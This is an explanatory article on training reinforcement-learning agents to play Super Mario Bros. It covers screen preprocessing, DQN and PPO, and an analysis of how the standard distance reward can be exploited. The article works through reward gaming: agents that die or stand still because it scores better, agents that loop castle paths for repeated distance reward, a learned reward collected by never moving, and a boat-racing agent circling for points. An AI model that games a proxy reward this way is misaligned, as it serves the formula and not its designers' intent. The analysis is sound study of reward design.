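# Training deep reinforcement learning agents to play Super Mario Bros from the screen: reward design and failure modes

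## The game, the screen input and how the agent learns

Super Mario Bros is a platform game that Nintendo released in 1985. Researchers have long used it to test deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The program that plays, called the agent, receives the screen image, presses buttons, and gets a number, the reward, after each press. Training makes the presses that led to more reward more likely. Anyone watching the game can see that the goal is to reach the end of the level alive, but the reward is a formula that somebody has to write. An agent can do well on that formula without doing what its author intended.

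The game also has many levels, so researchers can test whether an agent that has mastered one can play another. *Stack more levels* (Arimura, Li and Togelius, 2026) describes this question as still open for agents that act directly on what they observe. Strong planning programs exist, but they need a fast copy of the game to try out moves before making them, and many of the other successful agents have learned only particular levels.

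The evidence comes from arithmetic on the reward formula, experiments that change only the reward, reports of individual agents that found an exploit, tests on new levels and altered games, and observations of large language models. This evidence varies in strength. A report of one exploit proves that the failure can happen, but not how often. A controlled experiment can establish a cause, though often only for one level and a handful of training runs.

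### The game

The game has 32 levels, in eight worlds of four. Mario, the player's character, starts at the left of a level and has to reach the far right, where a flagpole stands. The fourth level of each world is a castle, which ends instead at an axe that drops the boss into lava. A clock counts down, from 400 in the first level, and Mario dies if it runs out. He also dies if he falls into a pit, or if he bumps into an enemy while he is small. A mushroom makes him big, and hitting an enemy then only shrinks him.

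The jump is the hardest control to learn. According to NES World's transcription of the *Super Mario Bros. Instruction Booklet*, Mario jumps higher the longer the player holds the A button, and higher still if he is running, which requires the B button. *JumpLab*, a testbed for jump motion in video games, attributes the effect of holding A to gravity, which is weaker while Mario rises than while he falls, so releasing the button early cuts the climb short.

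The game also keeps a score. The booklet lists 200 points for a coin, 50 for a smashed brick, 100 for stomping on a Goomba (the most common enemy), and a bonus for time left on the clock. Much of this has little to do with reaching the flag, so rewarding an agent for its score is different from rewarding it for finishing the level.

Experimenters run the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the original console. The standard software is *gym-super-mario-bros*, which Christian Kauten published on the Python package index PyPI in 2018. It lets an agent play the whole game with three lives, or any single level with one. An episode is one such attempt, and it ends when Mario wins, Mario dies or time runs out, according to the *Gym-Super-Mario-Bros* page in the manual for DI-engine, a reinforcement learning toolkit.

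### From the screen to a button press

In *Train a Mario-playing RL Agent*, a tutorial for the PyTorch machine-learning library, Feng, Subramanian and colleagues give the complete code for an agent that plays from the screen. The agent makes a decision as follows.

The emulator produces a colour picture of 240 by 256 pixels with three numbers per pixel, or 184,320 numbers in all. The code removes the colour, on the grounds that Mario's choices do not depend on the colour of the pipes or the sky, and shrinks the picture to 84 by 84 pixels. This leaves 7,056 numbers and a Mario about five pixels wide. A single picture does not show whether he is rising or falling, so the code stacks the four latest pictures into one block of 28,224 numbers, in which motion appears as differences between layers. Feng and colleagues call this block the state. Strictly, the state is everything in the emulator's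 memory and the block is a partial view of it, but the looser usage is common.

The network turns the block into one number for each available action. An action is a combination of buttons held down together. The console's controller has eight buttons, which makes 256 combinations, most of them useless, so the standard package supplies shorter lists. The list of five contains doing nothing and moving right, either alone or with A, B or both. The list of seven adds jumping on the spot and walking left, and the list of twelve adds the remaining leftward combinations plus up and down. Feng and colleagues cut the choice to two actions, walk right and jump right. This helps the agent a lot, because it cannot turn round or stand still on purpose. Its steady progress to the right is therefore due partly to the action list as well as to the reward.

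The emulator then holds the chosen action for four frames, adds up the reward from those frames, and returns the next picture. The game runs at roughly sixty frames a second, so the agent makes about fifteen decisions a second. The oldest of its four stacked pictures is twelve frames, or about a fifth of a second, behind the newest.

Most of this preparation goes back to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), though the exact settings vary. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) shrank the Mario screen to 42 by 42 pixels, used 14 actions and held each for six frames during training. Such choices can remove information the agent needs. Mnih and colleagues found that using only every fourth frame made the lasers in Space Invaders invisible because of the rate at which the lasers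 blink, so the researchers used every third frame for that game.

Holding an action for several frames saves computation and, in Mario, makes long jumps easier to find by accident. Pathak and colleagues point out that clearing a tall pipe or a wide gap can take the same action up to 12 times in a row. If an agent picks evenly at random from the list of seven actions, two of which press right and A together, 12 picks in a row will all be one of those two about once in 3.4 million attempts.

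In two52's forum thread *Help with Super Mario War*, a player who stepped through the original game frame by frame measured 53 frames from take-off to landing for a full standing jump. Mario rises more slowly than he falls, so the climb takes more than half of that time, and a full jump requires holding A for at least 27 frames. An agent that picks a random action every frame would practically never do this. If each action lasts four frames, a full jump takes seven picks, and the odds improve to about one in 6,400, or one in 128 with the two-action list of Feng and colleagues. Many obstacles need less than a full jump, but the jump must also start at the right spot and a level contains many obstacles, so random play almost never reaches the flag.

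### Return, discount and policy

Reinforcement learning maximises the return, the sum of rewards over the rest of the episode. An agent that maximised only its next reward would play badly, since a jump that clears a pit may bring no reward until Mario lands. Later rewards usually count for less in the sum. A reward that arrives *k* decisions later is multiplied by γ to the power *k*, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1.

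A small change in the discount factor can greatly change how much the agent values later rewards. Feng and colleagues use 0.9, and DI-engine's example configuration uses 0.99. At fifteen decisions a second, a reward three seconds away keeps 64% of its value with a factor of 0.99 and less than 1% with 0.9.

A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action based on the state, and here that rule is the neural network. Training changes the network's weights, the numbers inside it, so that the agent gets a higher return. The two most common algorithms in work on Mario change the weights in different ways.

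### DQN: learning what each action is worth

Before 2013, most successful reinforcement learning on visual tasks relied on features that people had designed by hand. Mnih and colleagues, at DeepMind, gave a network only the screen, the change in score, the signal that a game had ended and the list of possible actions. They trained it on seven Atari 2600 games, using the same network design for each. It outperformed all earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three: Breakout (168 points against 31), Enduro and Pong. On Seaquest it scored 1,705 points against the expert's 28,010, and it was also far behind on Q\*bert and Space Invaders. Mnih and colleagues attributed these weaker results to the games' need for strategies that extend over long stretches of time.

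The researchers made one change to the reward. Because scores differ in scale from game to game, they counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1 during training, whatever its size. They acknowledged that an agent trained this way cannot tell a large reward from a small one. Even in this first experiment, the agent was trained on a slightly different quantity from the one the researchers reported.

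Their method is the deep Q-network, or DQN. Q(s, a) stands for the return an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and plays as well as possible afterwards. With correct Q-values the agent would only have to pick the action with the highest one. It starts with arbitrary values instead, and corrects each of them towards a target:

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the state that followed, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in *s′*. The target tends to be a better estimate than the old value because part of it, *r*, is observed rather than estimated.

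Suppose the current value of "right" is 20. Mario moves right, the reward is 8, and the best action in the next state has a value of 25. With γ at 0.9, the target is 8 + 0.9 × 25 = 30.5, which is 10.5 above the old value. The learning rate sets the fraction of that gap the program closes, so at a rate of 0.1 the new value is 20 + 0.1 × 10.5 = 21.05. If Mario had died instead, with a reward of −15, there would be no next state, so the target would be −15 and the value would fall to 16.5.

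The arithmetic above applies to a program that stores its values in a table. A DQN instead adjusts the weights of a network to shrink the squared gap between its estimate and the target, which also changes the values of similar-looking screens. What the agent learns at one pit can therefore help it at another, but correcting the value of one screen can also make the values of other screens less accurate.

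A replay buffer is one of several additions that keep training stable. Successive screens are almost identical, so training on them in order would give the network long runs of one scene. The agent instead stores its steps in the buffer and trains on random samples from it. The code of Feng and colleagues samples 32 steps at a time from a buffer of 100,000. Ponnock and Ho (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros*, rebuilt the first level as a grid of tiles and found that in a buffer of 10,000 steps the frequent deaths overwrote the rare successes, so they increased it to 50,000.

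The target also causes trouble because it depends on the network being trained. Feng and colleagues compute it with a frozen copy of the network, which they refresh every 10,000 steps. They also use double DQN, in which the live network picks the best next action and the frozen copy estimates its value. This reduces overestimation, since the largest of several noisy estimates is usually too high.

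A DQN explores by taking random actions. At the start of training, every action is random. In the tutorial's code, the share of random actions then shrinks by a tiny fraction at each step until it reaches 10%, after about 9.2 million steps. Even then, roughly half of all sequences of seven decisions include at least one random action, which is awkward in a game that relies on long button presses. Feng and colleagues recommend training for at least 40,000 episodes.

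### PPO: adjusting the policy directly

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the other common method, PPO. Its network outputs a probability for each action, and the agent samples its action from them, so exploration comes from the policy's randomness. The program also learns V(s), the expected return from state s under the current policy. The advantage *A* of an action is how much better it turned out than V(s) predicted. In its simplest form, it is r + γV(s′) − V(s). With the numbers used above (a reward of 8, a next state worth 25, a present state worth 20), it is again 10.5.

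Training should make actions with a positive advantage more likely. The danger lies in overdoing it: the experience came from the old policy, and a large change on the strength of one batch can wreck a policy that worked. PPO divides the new probability of an action by the old one, calls the result the ratio ρ, and maximises the average of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. The range runs from 0.8 to 1.2 when ε is 0.2, the value that did best in their tests.

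If the old policy jumped in this state with a probability of 0.10 and the advantage of jumping was 10.5, raising the probability to 0.12 makes the ratio 1.2 and the term 12.6. Raising it to 0.15 would make the term 15.75 without the clip, but with the clip it stays at 12.6, so this sample doesn't push the probability above 0.12 until the agent has gathered new experience. For a fatal action with an advantage of −35, lowering the probability from 0.10 to 0.08 improves the term from −35 to −28, and lowering it further gains nothing. Taking the minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If the probability of the fatal action had risen to 0.15, the term would be the unclipped −52.5 rather than the clipped −42, so the sample would still push the probability back down.

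Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 without it. The negative average, worse than random, was largely due to very poor results on one task. They also compared PPO with two other methods on 49 Atari games. PPO had the highest average score over the whole of training on 30 games, but the highest score over the last hundred episodes on only 19. ACER, a more complicated method, won 28 games on the second measure. PPO's advantage on these games was its fast learning and simplicity, more than its final scores.

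*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) starts with DQN and a series of fixes to it, then covers PPO and MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game, and finally training language models on human feedback and training them to reason. PPO is also used for language models, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same clipped formula in the background to its own method. Work on Mario has stayed closer to the original algorithms. Ponnock and Ho still train a DQN, and Arimura and colleagues still use PPO.

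### Kinds of reward

Nothing in either algorithm refers to flags or castles. Whatever the agent learns about the goal has to come through *r*.

The reward closest to the designer's goal would be a single point for touching the flag. That is a sparse reward, one that random play seldom earns, since random button presses rarely produce even one long jump. Until the agent first finishes a level by luck, every episode scores the same, so the agent can't tell better play from worse. A dense reward arrives at nearly every step, for instance for each pixel Mario moves to the right. The agent can learn from it at once, but it is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. As a compromise, Arimura and colleagues give 1 point each time Mario first reaches a new checkpoint, with checkpoints 16 tiles apart, and 5 points for a win, which leaves the agent free to wander between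 checkpoints.

Ponnock and Ho trained a DQN that won 10.6% of its final episodes on a bare version of the first level, and 93.4% once they had added blocks that gave small rewards when Mario hit them. They credit the denser rewards. However, both versions gave half a point for every step to the right, so rewards were not sparse even in the bare one. The second version also added the nearby blocks to the agent's input, which may explain some of the improvement.

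These rewards are all extrinsic, meaning that the environment or its designer supplies them. An agent can also compute an intrinsic reward for itself. In experiments by Pathak and colleagues, the agent earned reward in Mario only for encountering things it had failed to predict. Most work on the game uses a dense extrinsic reward, very often the one built into the standard package. That reward is the distance moved to the right minus clock ticks and a penalty for dying, with no term for reaching the flag.

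## What the standard reward asks for, worked out on paper

The reward formula in the standard package is short enough that you can work out most of its consequences by arithmetic before training an agent, and several are surprising.

According to PyPI's *Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym*, the page that documents the package, the reward assumes that the aim is to get as far right as possible, as fast as possible, without dying. At each step the package computes

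r = v + c + d

Here *v* is Mario's horizontal position after the step minus his position before it, in pixels. *c* is −1 when the game clock ticks and 0 otherwise, and *d* is −15 when Mario dies and 0 otherwise. The package then clips the total to between −15 and 15.

The page mistakenly defines *c* as the earlier clock reading minus the later one. The clock counts down, so this difference is +1 at every tick, and an agent trained on it would be rewarded for wasting time. The lines below the definition give the intended sign, which is negative.

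A step here is a single frame, and the agent usually makes one decision every four frames. Mario runs at two or three pixels per frame, so clipping never changes the reward for ordinary movement. It matters only when Mario dies or his position changes suddenly.

### Distance, death and the flag

Leave the discount factor aside for a moment and add up the distance rewards of one episode. If Mario's successive positions are x₀, x₁, and so on up to x_T, the sum is

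(x₁ − x₀) + (x₂ − x₁) + … + (x_T − x_{T−1}) = x_T − x₀

When the changes in position are added up, every position between the first and the last cancels out. Mario starts the first level at position 40. If he runs to 500, walks back to 300 and returns to 500, the agent earns 460, loses 200 and earns 200 again, which leaves 460. Pacing back and forth therefore earns nothing, while the time penalty keeps adding up.

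The penalty for dying is 15 points, which is less than Mario earns by advancing one tile, since tiles are 16 pixels wide and each pixel of progress earns a point. Suppose Mario stands at the edge of a pit that the agent has not learned to cross. A jump that carries him 40 pixels before he falls off the screen earns 40 − 15 = 25 points. Stopping at the edge earns nothing, and the clock keeps running. A fatal jump therefore scores higher than stopping whenever it covers at least one tile.

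When an agent dies, it mainly loses the reward for the ground it would have covered afterwards. At a steady 8 pixels per decision, that reward is worth 8 / (1 − 0.9) = 80 points with a discount factor of 0.9, and 800 with a factor of 0.99. An agent that expects to keep advancing therefore has a strong reason to stay alive, while one that expects no further progress has only the 15-point death penalty to avoid.

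The package's flag_get field reports whether Mario has reached the flag, but the reward formula doesn't use it, so finishing a level adds no reward in itself. A PPO agent published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, completed level 1-2 in all 100 of its test runs and reached position 3,129. The standard reward would give about 3,090 points for that distance, starting from position 40. An agent that died one tile earlier would get 16 fewer points for distance and lose 15 for dying, so it would score about 1% less. A designer who watched only the average reward could easily miss the difference between an agent that always finishes and one that always dies at the last obstacle.

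When the agent plays the whole game, reaching the flag indirectly earns reward, because the agent can then collect more by advancing through the next level. In the single-level version, which much of the research uses, the episode ends at the flag, so the agent earns nothing further this way.

### Stuck at a wall

If Mario is in front of a pipe that the agent can't clear, and an enemy is walking towards him, the agent can't gain any more distance. It can dodge the enemy and wait, or it can let the enemy kill Mario. If Mario dies, the agent loses 15 points at once. If it waits, it loses one point per clock tick, and the discount factor determines how much the later ticks count.

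Assume that the clock ticks every 24 frames, which is six decisions at four frames each, and that the first tick comes immediately. Waiting for ever then costs

1 + γ⁶ + γ¹² + … = 1 / (1 − γ⁶)

Feng and colleagues' code sets γ to 0.9, so γ⁶ is 0.531 and an agent that waits loses 2.1 points. DI-engine sets γ to 0.99, so γ⁶ is 0.941 and an agent that waits loses 17.1 points. Although both agents have the same reward, the first does better to stand still and the second does better to die.

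Mario can't wait forever, because he dies when the 400 ticks on the clock run out, but this doesn't change the ranking. Delaying death by one tick loses 1 point and reduces the discounted death penalty by 15 × (1 − γ⁶), which is 7.0 points when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 0.88 points when it is 0.99. Waiting one more tick therefore increases the discounted return at 0.9 and decreases it at 0.99, however much time is left. The two effects cancel at a discount factor of about 0.9886.

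The number of frames per action matters too, because the discount applies once per decision while the clock runs in frames.

| Discount factor | Frames per action | Decisions per clock tick | Cost of waiting | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 6 | 2.1 | waiting |
| 0.98 | 4 | 6 | 8.8 | waiting |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24 | 4.7 | waiting |
| 0.99 | 4 | 6 | 17.1 | dying |
| 0.99 | 6 | 4 | 25.4 | dying |

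The number of frames for which an agent holds each action can change which behavior the reward favors. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that picks a new action every frame should earn a higher return by waiting at the wall than by dying there. If it holds each action for four frames, dying should earn the higher return.

In the four-frame case, dying is only slightly better than waiting. If the clock ticked every 28 frames instead of 24, waiting would lose 14.7 points and would be the better choice. The calculation also assumes that Mario can die close to where he is. If he had to walk back to a pit, the agent would lose a point for every pixel, and about two pixels would erase the advantage. The preference for waiting at a discount factor of 0.9 is much less sensitive to such changes, because waiting loses 2.1 points and dying loses 15.

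With a discount factor of 0.9, the clock penalty only slightly lowers the return from standing still. It doesn't stop an agent that sees no way forward from doing so, although the PyPI page says "the penalty prevents the agent from standing still". The plain sum of rewards, which researchers often report, doesn't reveal the problem. An agent that waits at the start of a level until time runs out collects −415, and one that dies there at once collects −15. By that measure, the agent trained with 0.9 chose the worse option by 400 points, even though it correctly maximised the discounted return it was given.

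An agent that prefers to wait at the wall on its last life should prefer to die there while it has lives to spare. In the three-life version of the game, Mario goes back to an earlier point after a death, and the agent can earn reward for the same distance again. His position drops suddenly when this happens, but clipping limits the penalty to 15 points. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent would lose 15 points for the death and at most 13.5 for the drop, then gain about 65 from the new run. The net gain is about 36 points, compared with a loss of 2.1 for waiting.

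A designer might respond by raising the death penalty. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Supermario*, a version of the environment that reports distance, time, death, coins and defeated enemies as five separate rewards, lists the death penalty as 25. If a designer simply added its distance, time and death terms, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would prefer waiting at the wall to dying, because the penalty for waiting is 17.1 and the penalty for dying is 25. Raising the penalty to 25 in the standard package would have almost no effect, because the clip would reduce it to 15.

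A heavy penalty for dying can also discourage an agent from attempting the difficult jumps it needs to practise. Suppose the penalty were 100, with no clipping, and the discount factor were 0.9. In the pit example, a failed jump of 40 pixels would score −60, a successful one would lead to future rewards worth about 80, and waiting at the edge would score −2.1. Jumping would then be better than waiting only if the chance of success were above 41%. A beginner's chance is far lower, so it would do better to stop at the edge. With a penalty of 15, even a certain failure scores better than stopping, so the standard reward encourages the agent to keep attempting jumps, though it also gives it little reason to avoid dying.

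### Shaping that leaves the goal alone

Much of the trouble comes from treating distance as the goal when it was meant as a hint about how to reach the flag. Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a theorem about shaping rewards that act only as hints.

Start with a reward R that expresses the real goal. Choose any function Φ (phi) that gives each state a number, called its potential. At every step from a state *s* to the next state *s′*, add the extra reward

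F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem holds that the policies that were best under R are also the best under R + F. The proof takes one line of addition. Over an episode that runs from s₀ to s_T, the discounted extra rewards sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate terms cancel again. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change where it starts, so the extra reward shifts every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. In a task that never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches 0 as T grows, as long as the potential is bounded.

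The potential of a final state must be 0. If it is above 0, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) rewards the agent for ending the episode in some places rather than others, and the best policy can change. The potential must also stay fixed. In the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) states the guarantee only for potentials that do not vary over time, and asks when such guarantees still hold with replay buffers and reward normalisation. If Φ changes during training, old steps in the buffer carry the old potentials, and the terms in the proof no longer cancel.

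The distance reward looks very much like F with Mario's position as the potential, and the difference between the two is instructive. Write *x* for his position before a step and *x′* for the position after it. With Φ = x,

v = x′ − x = (γx′ − x) + (1 − γ)x′ = F + (1 − γ)x′

The distance reward is the sum of a shaping term and a bonus, given at every decision, that is larger the farther right the agent is. If the agent stands still at position 1,000 and the discount factor is 0.9, the bonus is 100 points and the shaping term is −100, so the distance reward is 0.

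The package also breaks the condition on final states, because it does not take the potential back when the episode ends. Adding up the whole episode gives a discounted distance reward of

−x₀ + γᵀx_T + (1 − γ)(x₁ + γx₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹x_T)

The leftover γᵀx_T equals the discounted reward the agent would receive from collecting (1 − γ)x_T at every step forever after the end. Under the distance reward, the return is therefore the same as if Mario stayed where he died and kept receiving the reward for that position. This is why death lowers the return so little beyond the 15 points and the ground not yet covered.

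The same expression also shows that going right and staying there always earns more reward than pacing, which the plain sum did not settle. With discounting, the reward for an early step right slightly outweighs the penalty for a later step left, so walking right and back yields a small positive return. But the return depends on the agent's position at each decision, and walking back lowers that position.

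Proper shaping would not repair the standard reward. If a designer replaced *v* with F, set the potential of every final state to 0, and kept the clock and death terms, then by the theorem the best policies would be the best ones for the clock and death terms alone. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted clock penalty for finishing a level after *N* ticks is 17.1 × (1 − 0.941ᴺ) points, which exceeds the 15-point death penalty once *N* reaches 35, or 14 seconds of play. Even a fast run through the first level takes longer than that, so the best policy at the start of the level would be to die.

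By the theorem, shaping preserves whatever behaviour the original reward favours, so it can't supply a goal that the reward lacks. The designer would need to add a bonus for reaching the flag, as some experimenters do. For a level that takes 60 ticks, or 24 seconds, the bonus would have to exceed 60 points for finishing to score better than dying immediately. In the unmodified package, the reward for being far to the right makes running worthwhile, so it is part of the goal and not just a hint.

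### Castles that send Mario back

In most levels, moving right is nearly the same as approaching the end, but in a few castles, moving right along the wrong path sends Mario back. Super Mario Wiki's *World 4-4 (Super Mario Bros.)* describes two such puzzles in a row. In the first, the passage splits into an upper path that leads on and a lower path that returns Mario to the start of the puzzle. In the second, it splits into three paths, and only the bottom one leads to the boss. The other two return Mario to the lava pits at the start of that hall. Castle 7-4 has the same kind of puzzle, according to Super Mario Wiki's *World 7-4 (Super Mario Bros.)*.

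The agent keeps nearly all the reward it earns on each lap, because the return is a single sudden jump and the clip limits the penalty for it. By the documented formula, a backward jump of 1,000 pixels gives −1,000 before the clip and −15 after it. If the software discarded the jump as a glitch, there would be no penalty, and each lap would earn 15 points more. If the package instead subtracted the full distance of each return, a lap would earn nothing, just as pacing earns nothing.

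In an illustrative loop of 1,000 pixels, an agent that runs at 8 pixels per decision completes a lap in 125 decisions, or about 21 ticks of the clock. It earns 1,000 points for distance and loses 15 for the jump and 21 for time, which leaves 964. It can run 19 laps in the 400 ticks on the clock, for about 18,000 points. Finishing the castle earns the points for its length once and ends the episode.

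Discounting reduces the incentive to loop but doesn't remove it. If Mario is at the fork with 1,000 pixels of new ground left on the right path, then with a discount factor of 0.99, finishing is worth about 560 points and looping until time runs out about 777. Without the clip, looping would be worth only about 385, and finishing would be the better policy. The clip, which is meant to keep rewards to a manageable size, thus creates the incentive to go in circles. At 0.9, an agent has practically no reason to prefer either path, because their different endings are 125 decisions away and their values at the fork differ by less than a thousandth of a point. The best-known case of looping for reward is a boat-racing agent that circled for bonus points instead of finishing its race.

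Agents do have trouble with these castles. The README of a PPO project, reposted as CSDN's *[PYTORCH] Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for playing Super Mario Bros*, reports that its agents completed 29 of the 32 levels, all except 4-4, 7-4 and 8-4. The project's author blames wrong paths that lead back to parts of the level already covered. A later summary, SourcePulse's *Super-mario-bros-PPO-pytorch by vietnh1009*, reports that the same project completed 31 levels, all except 8-4.

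These failures fit the calculation, but they don't confirm it. The README gives no reward formula, and michaelburge.us' *marai agent* (2019) also failed on 4-4 and 8-4, though it had no distance reward and instead earned reward for reaching screens it couldn't predict. Choosing the right path in these castles brings no immediate reward under any of these schemes, and the later stretches are difficult in their own right.

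One remedy is to reward each stretch of ground only once. dgriff777's *RL Mario Pytorch*, which trained a single network on all 32 levels, gives points only when Mario gets further right than he has been before. Repeating a lap therefore earns nothing, but the reward now depends on Mario's furthest position so far, which the screen doesn't show. The same move on the same screen may earn 8 points on the first lap and nothing on the second. An agent that finds the right path after taking a wrong one may also get no reward until it passes its previous best.

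That may be why the new rule was not enough for 7-4. The game plays a sound when Mario solves the puzzle there, and dgriff777 gave the agent reward points for triggering it. The agent still had to find the path itself. dgriff777 also added a penalty to keep the agent out of warp zones, hidden shortcuts to later worlds, because the project aimed to play every level. Both changes add information about the goal that distance doesn't capture, and both required someone who already knew where rewarding distance would lead the agent the wrong way.

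### The best policy and the learned one

These calculations compare policies by the return they would earn, so they show which policy is better under the reward formula but not which one training will find. An agent that stands at a wall may be following the best policy for its reward and discount factor, or it may never have discovered the jump that clears it.

The second explanation is plausible for an agent like that of Feng and colleagues. A full jump takes seven jump actions in a row, which random play produces once in 128 tries at the start of training. Late in training, only one action in twenty is a random jump. If the network has settled on walking right at a pipe that needs a full jump, the chance of seven random jumps in a row is about one in 1.3 billion. The agent would keep pushing against the pipe even though clearing it would bring far more reward.

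A stuck agent alone is poor evidence about what its reward favours. The agent described on michaelburge.us, which was trained on unpredictability, also sometimes stood still or got stuck at a wall, usually until further training fixed the problem. It had neither the standard distance reward nor the standard death penalty, so the wait-or-die calculation can't explain its lapses.

Small differences in return are also hard to learn. At a discount factor of 0.99, dying at the wall returns 2.1 points more than waiting, while an agent with open ground ahead may expect a return of 800. A network estimating values across that range can easily be wrong by more than 2.1 points, and the agent's choice between waiting and dying would then depend on the network's errors.

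The PPO project shows how much depends on the training itself. Its author reports completing the 29 levels by changing only the learning rate between attempts. On level 1-3, 70 attempts failed before a rate of 0.00007 worked. The author's earlier agent, trained with an older algorithm called A3C, never completed more than 9 levels, however much the author tuned it.

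## Experiments that change the reward and compare the agents

Experimenters test how a reward affects an agent by training several agents that differ in one part of the reward or the training procedure, then counting how often each finishes the level. The comparisons for Super Mario Bros are small. Several are student projects, and most use only the first level, 1-1.

### A bonus for the flag and a start from human play

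The standard reward includes no bonus for reaching the flag. In a 2025 student project at Stanford University, Zahedi, Kuhn and Yee trained a DQN agent that jumped aimlessly near the flag until they added a bonus of 100 points for reaching it.

This may be because little reward remains near the flag. In the middle of a level, an agent that runs steadily with a discount factor of 0.9 can expect about 80 points from the ground ahead. Twenty pixels from the flag, it can expect at most 20, so good and bad actions differ by only a few points, and errors in the network's estimates can change which one the agent chooses. A bonus of 100 makes the difference large again, though only near the flag if the discount factor is low. At 0.9, the bonus is worth less than one point from 44 decisions away, or about three seconds of play. At 0.99, it doesn't fall below one point until about 30 seconds away.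 The designer also has to add the bonus after the package clips the reward, because clipping would cut it to 15.

The Stanford agent finished level 1-1 in 7% of attempts when it was trained from scratch. With a warm start, in which it learned from human demonstrations before continuing by trial and error, it finished 33% of attempts with one kind of demonstration and 60% with another. Demonstrations show the agent long jumps that random play hardly ever produces, and a better reward can't easily make up for their absence. A PPO agent outperformed all the DQN agents, finishing 96.32% of its attempts.

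The agent that beat level 1-1 never finished level 1-2, even after more training. Level 1-2 can be learned from the screen, though. In *SuperMarioBros-NES Level1-2 PPO*, tsilva trained the PPO agent mentioned earlier on that level for 7.5 million steps, and it finished the level in all 100 test runs. Its reward combined progress with a bonus of 50 for finishing and a penalty of 25 for dying. The agent always took its most probable action in the test, so if the emulator also started every run in the same way, the 100 runs would be identical and provide no more evidence than one.

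### Rewards that pay by the step

Adding the same number to the reward at every step changes what the agent gains by making the episode longer or shorter, even though the number is the same for every action. This effect appeared in two experiments on Mario.

*Internal Model from Observations for Reward Shaping* (Kimura, Tachibana and colleagues, 2018) compared four rewards on level 1-1, using the same learning algorithm, A3C, for each. Three were the distance moved to the right, the change in the game's score, and a curiosity reward from Pathak and colleagues. For the fourth, the researchers used 15 video recordings of five expert players, with no record of the buttons pressed, to train a network to predict the next frame. The agent earned more reward the closer the actual next frame was to the prediction, on the theory that an agent plays like an expert if its game looks like an expert's.

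This reward was originally 1 minus the prediction error, and an agent could collect it by never moving. No enemies appear at the start of the level until Mario moves, so the picture stays the same and is easy to predict. Kimura and colleagues fixed this by giving no reward unless the error fell below 0.025, a threshold they based on the reward for standing still at the start. If the threshold matches the error for standing still, an agent that never moved earned about 0.975 points per decision out of a possible 1.

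Leaving out the 1 would have caused the opposite problem, because every decision would have earned a negative reward and the agent could have reduced its total penalty by dying early. The threshold avoids both problems at the start of the level, but it was tuned to that scene. An agent might still earn reward by standing and waiting in an equally predictable scene later in the level.

With the threshold in place, the learned reward led to faster learning than score or curiosity and produced a good policy sooner than distance did. The comparison covers little of the level, though. After about three million steps, the agent trained on distance reached an average position of only 650, which is about a fifth of the way to the flag if positions are in pixels. The learned reward also drew on expert play, while the other three rewards did not.

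Folkers, in *Backup policies for safe reinforcement learning in Mario*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, tried to make training safer. The agent could only walk right or jump right. Whenever Mario came within 20 pixels of a Goomba or a pit, on a screen shrunk to 84 pixels across, a second policy with its own reward took over. Folkers tested two versions of that reward. If *D* is the distance to the nearest threat and *R* the standard reward, they were

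0.99 · D + 0.01 · R

and the same expression minus 20.

At a distance of 15 pixels, the first version adds about 15 points per decision and the second subtracts about 5. Running over open ground adds roughly 8. Folkers meant the first version to encourage the agent to keep away, but it rewards staying fairly close to a Goomba more than leaving it behind. The second penalizes every decision near a threat, so an agent does best to meet as few threats as possible. Both versions also multiply the standard reward by 0.01, which reduces the penalty for dying from 15 points to 0.15.

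The agent trained with the second reward learned to clear the first Goomba, but then it kept pushing against a pipe until time ran out. It was the only agent with a clearly lower death count. Folkers suggests it was avoiding the threats further into the level, and the reward formula supports that interpretation.

An agent may also get stuck at a pipe because it has settled on a single action. None of the agents in the thesis learned to play, and in longer runs some of them suddenly settled on one action, with the probability of the other action falling to about one in eight billion. These agents also got stuck at the first or second pipe. An agent that always chooses to jump right can't clear a pipe, because the game ignores a held jump button after Mario lands. Two runs with identical settings sometimes ended in very different policies, so one agent getting stuck at one pipe is weak evidence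 about the reward.

Folkers also tried discount factors between 0.85 and 1 and found that agents with lower ones got stuck earlier in the level. This agrees with the calculation in the previous section, where waiting at a wall was better than dying at 0.9 but slightly worse at 0.99. It also fits the simpler idea that an agent with a short horizon gains less from learning a long jump.

### One reward, four ways of learning

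Ponnock and Ho published their full reward table and tested four learning methods on it. Their copy of level 1-1 is a grid of 212 by 14 tiles. Instead of pixels, the agent receives Mario's column and row, the phase of his jump and, in the fuller versions, codes for nearby blocks and enemies. It can stand still, move right or jump. Every jump follows the same arc, so the agent never has to learn how long to hold the button. The results are about rewards and learning methods, and they don't show how hard the game is to learn from the screen.

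| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaching the flagpole | +100 |
| Dying | −50 |
| Moving one step right | +0.5 |
| Standing still | −0.1 |
| Breaking a brick | +1 |
| Hitting a question block | +3 |
| Stomping on an enemy | +5 |

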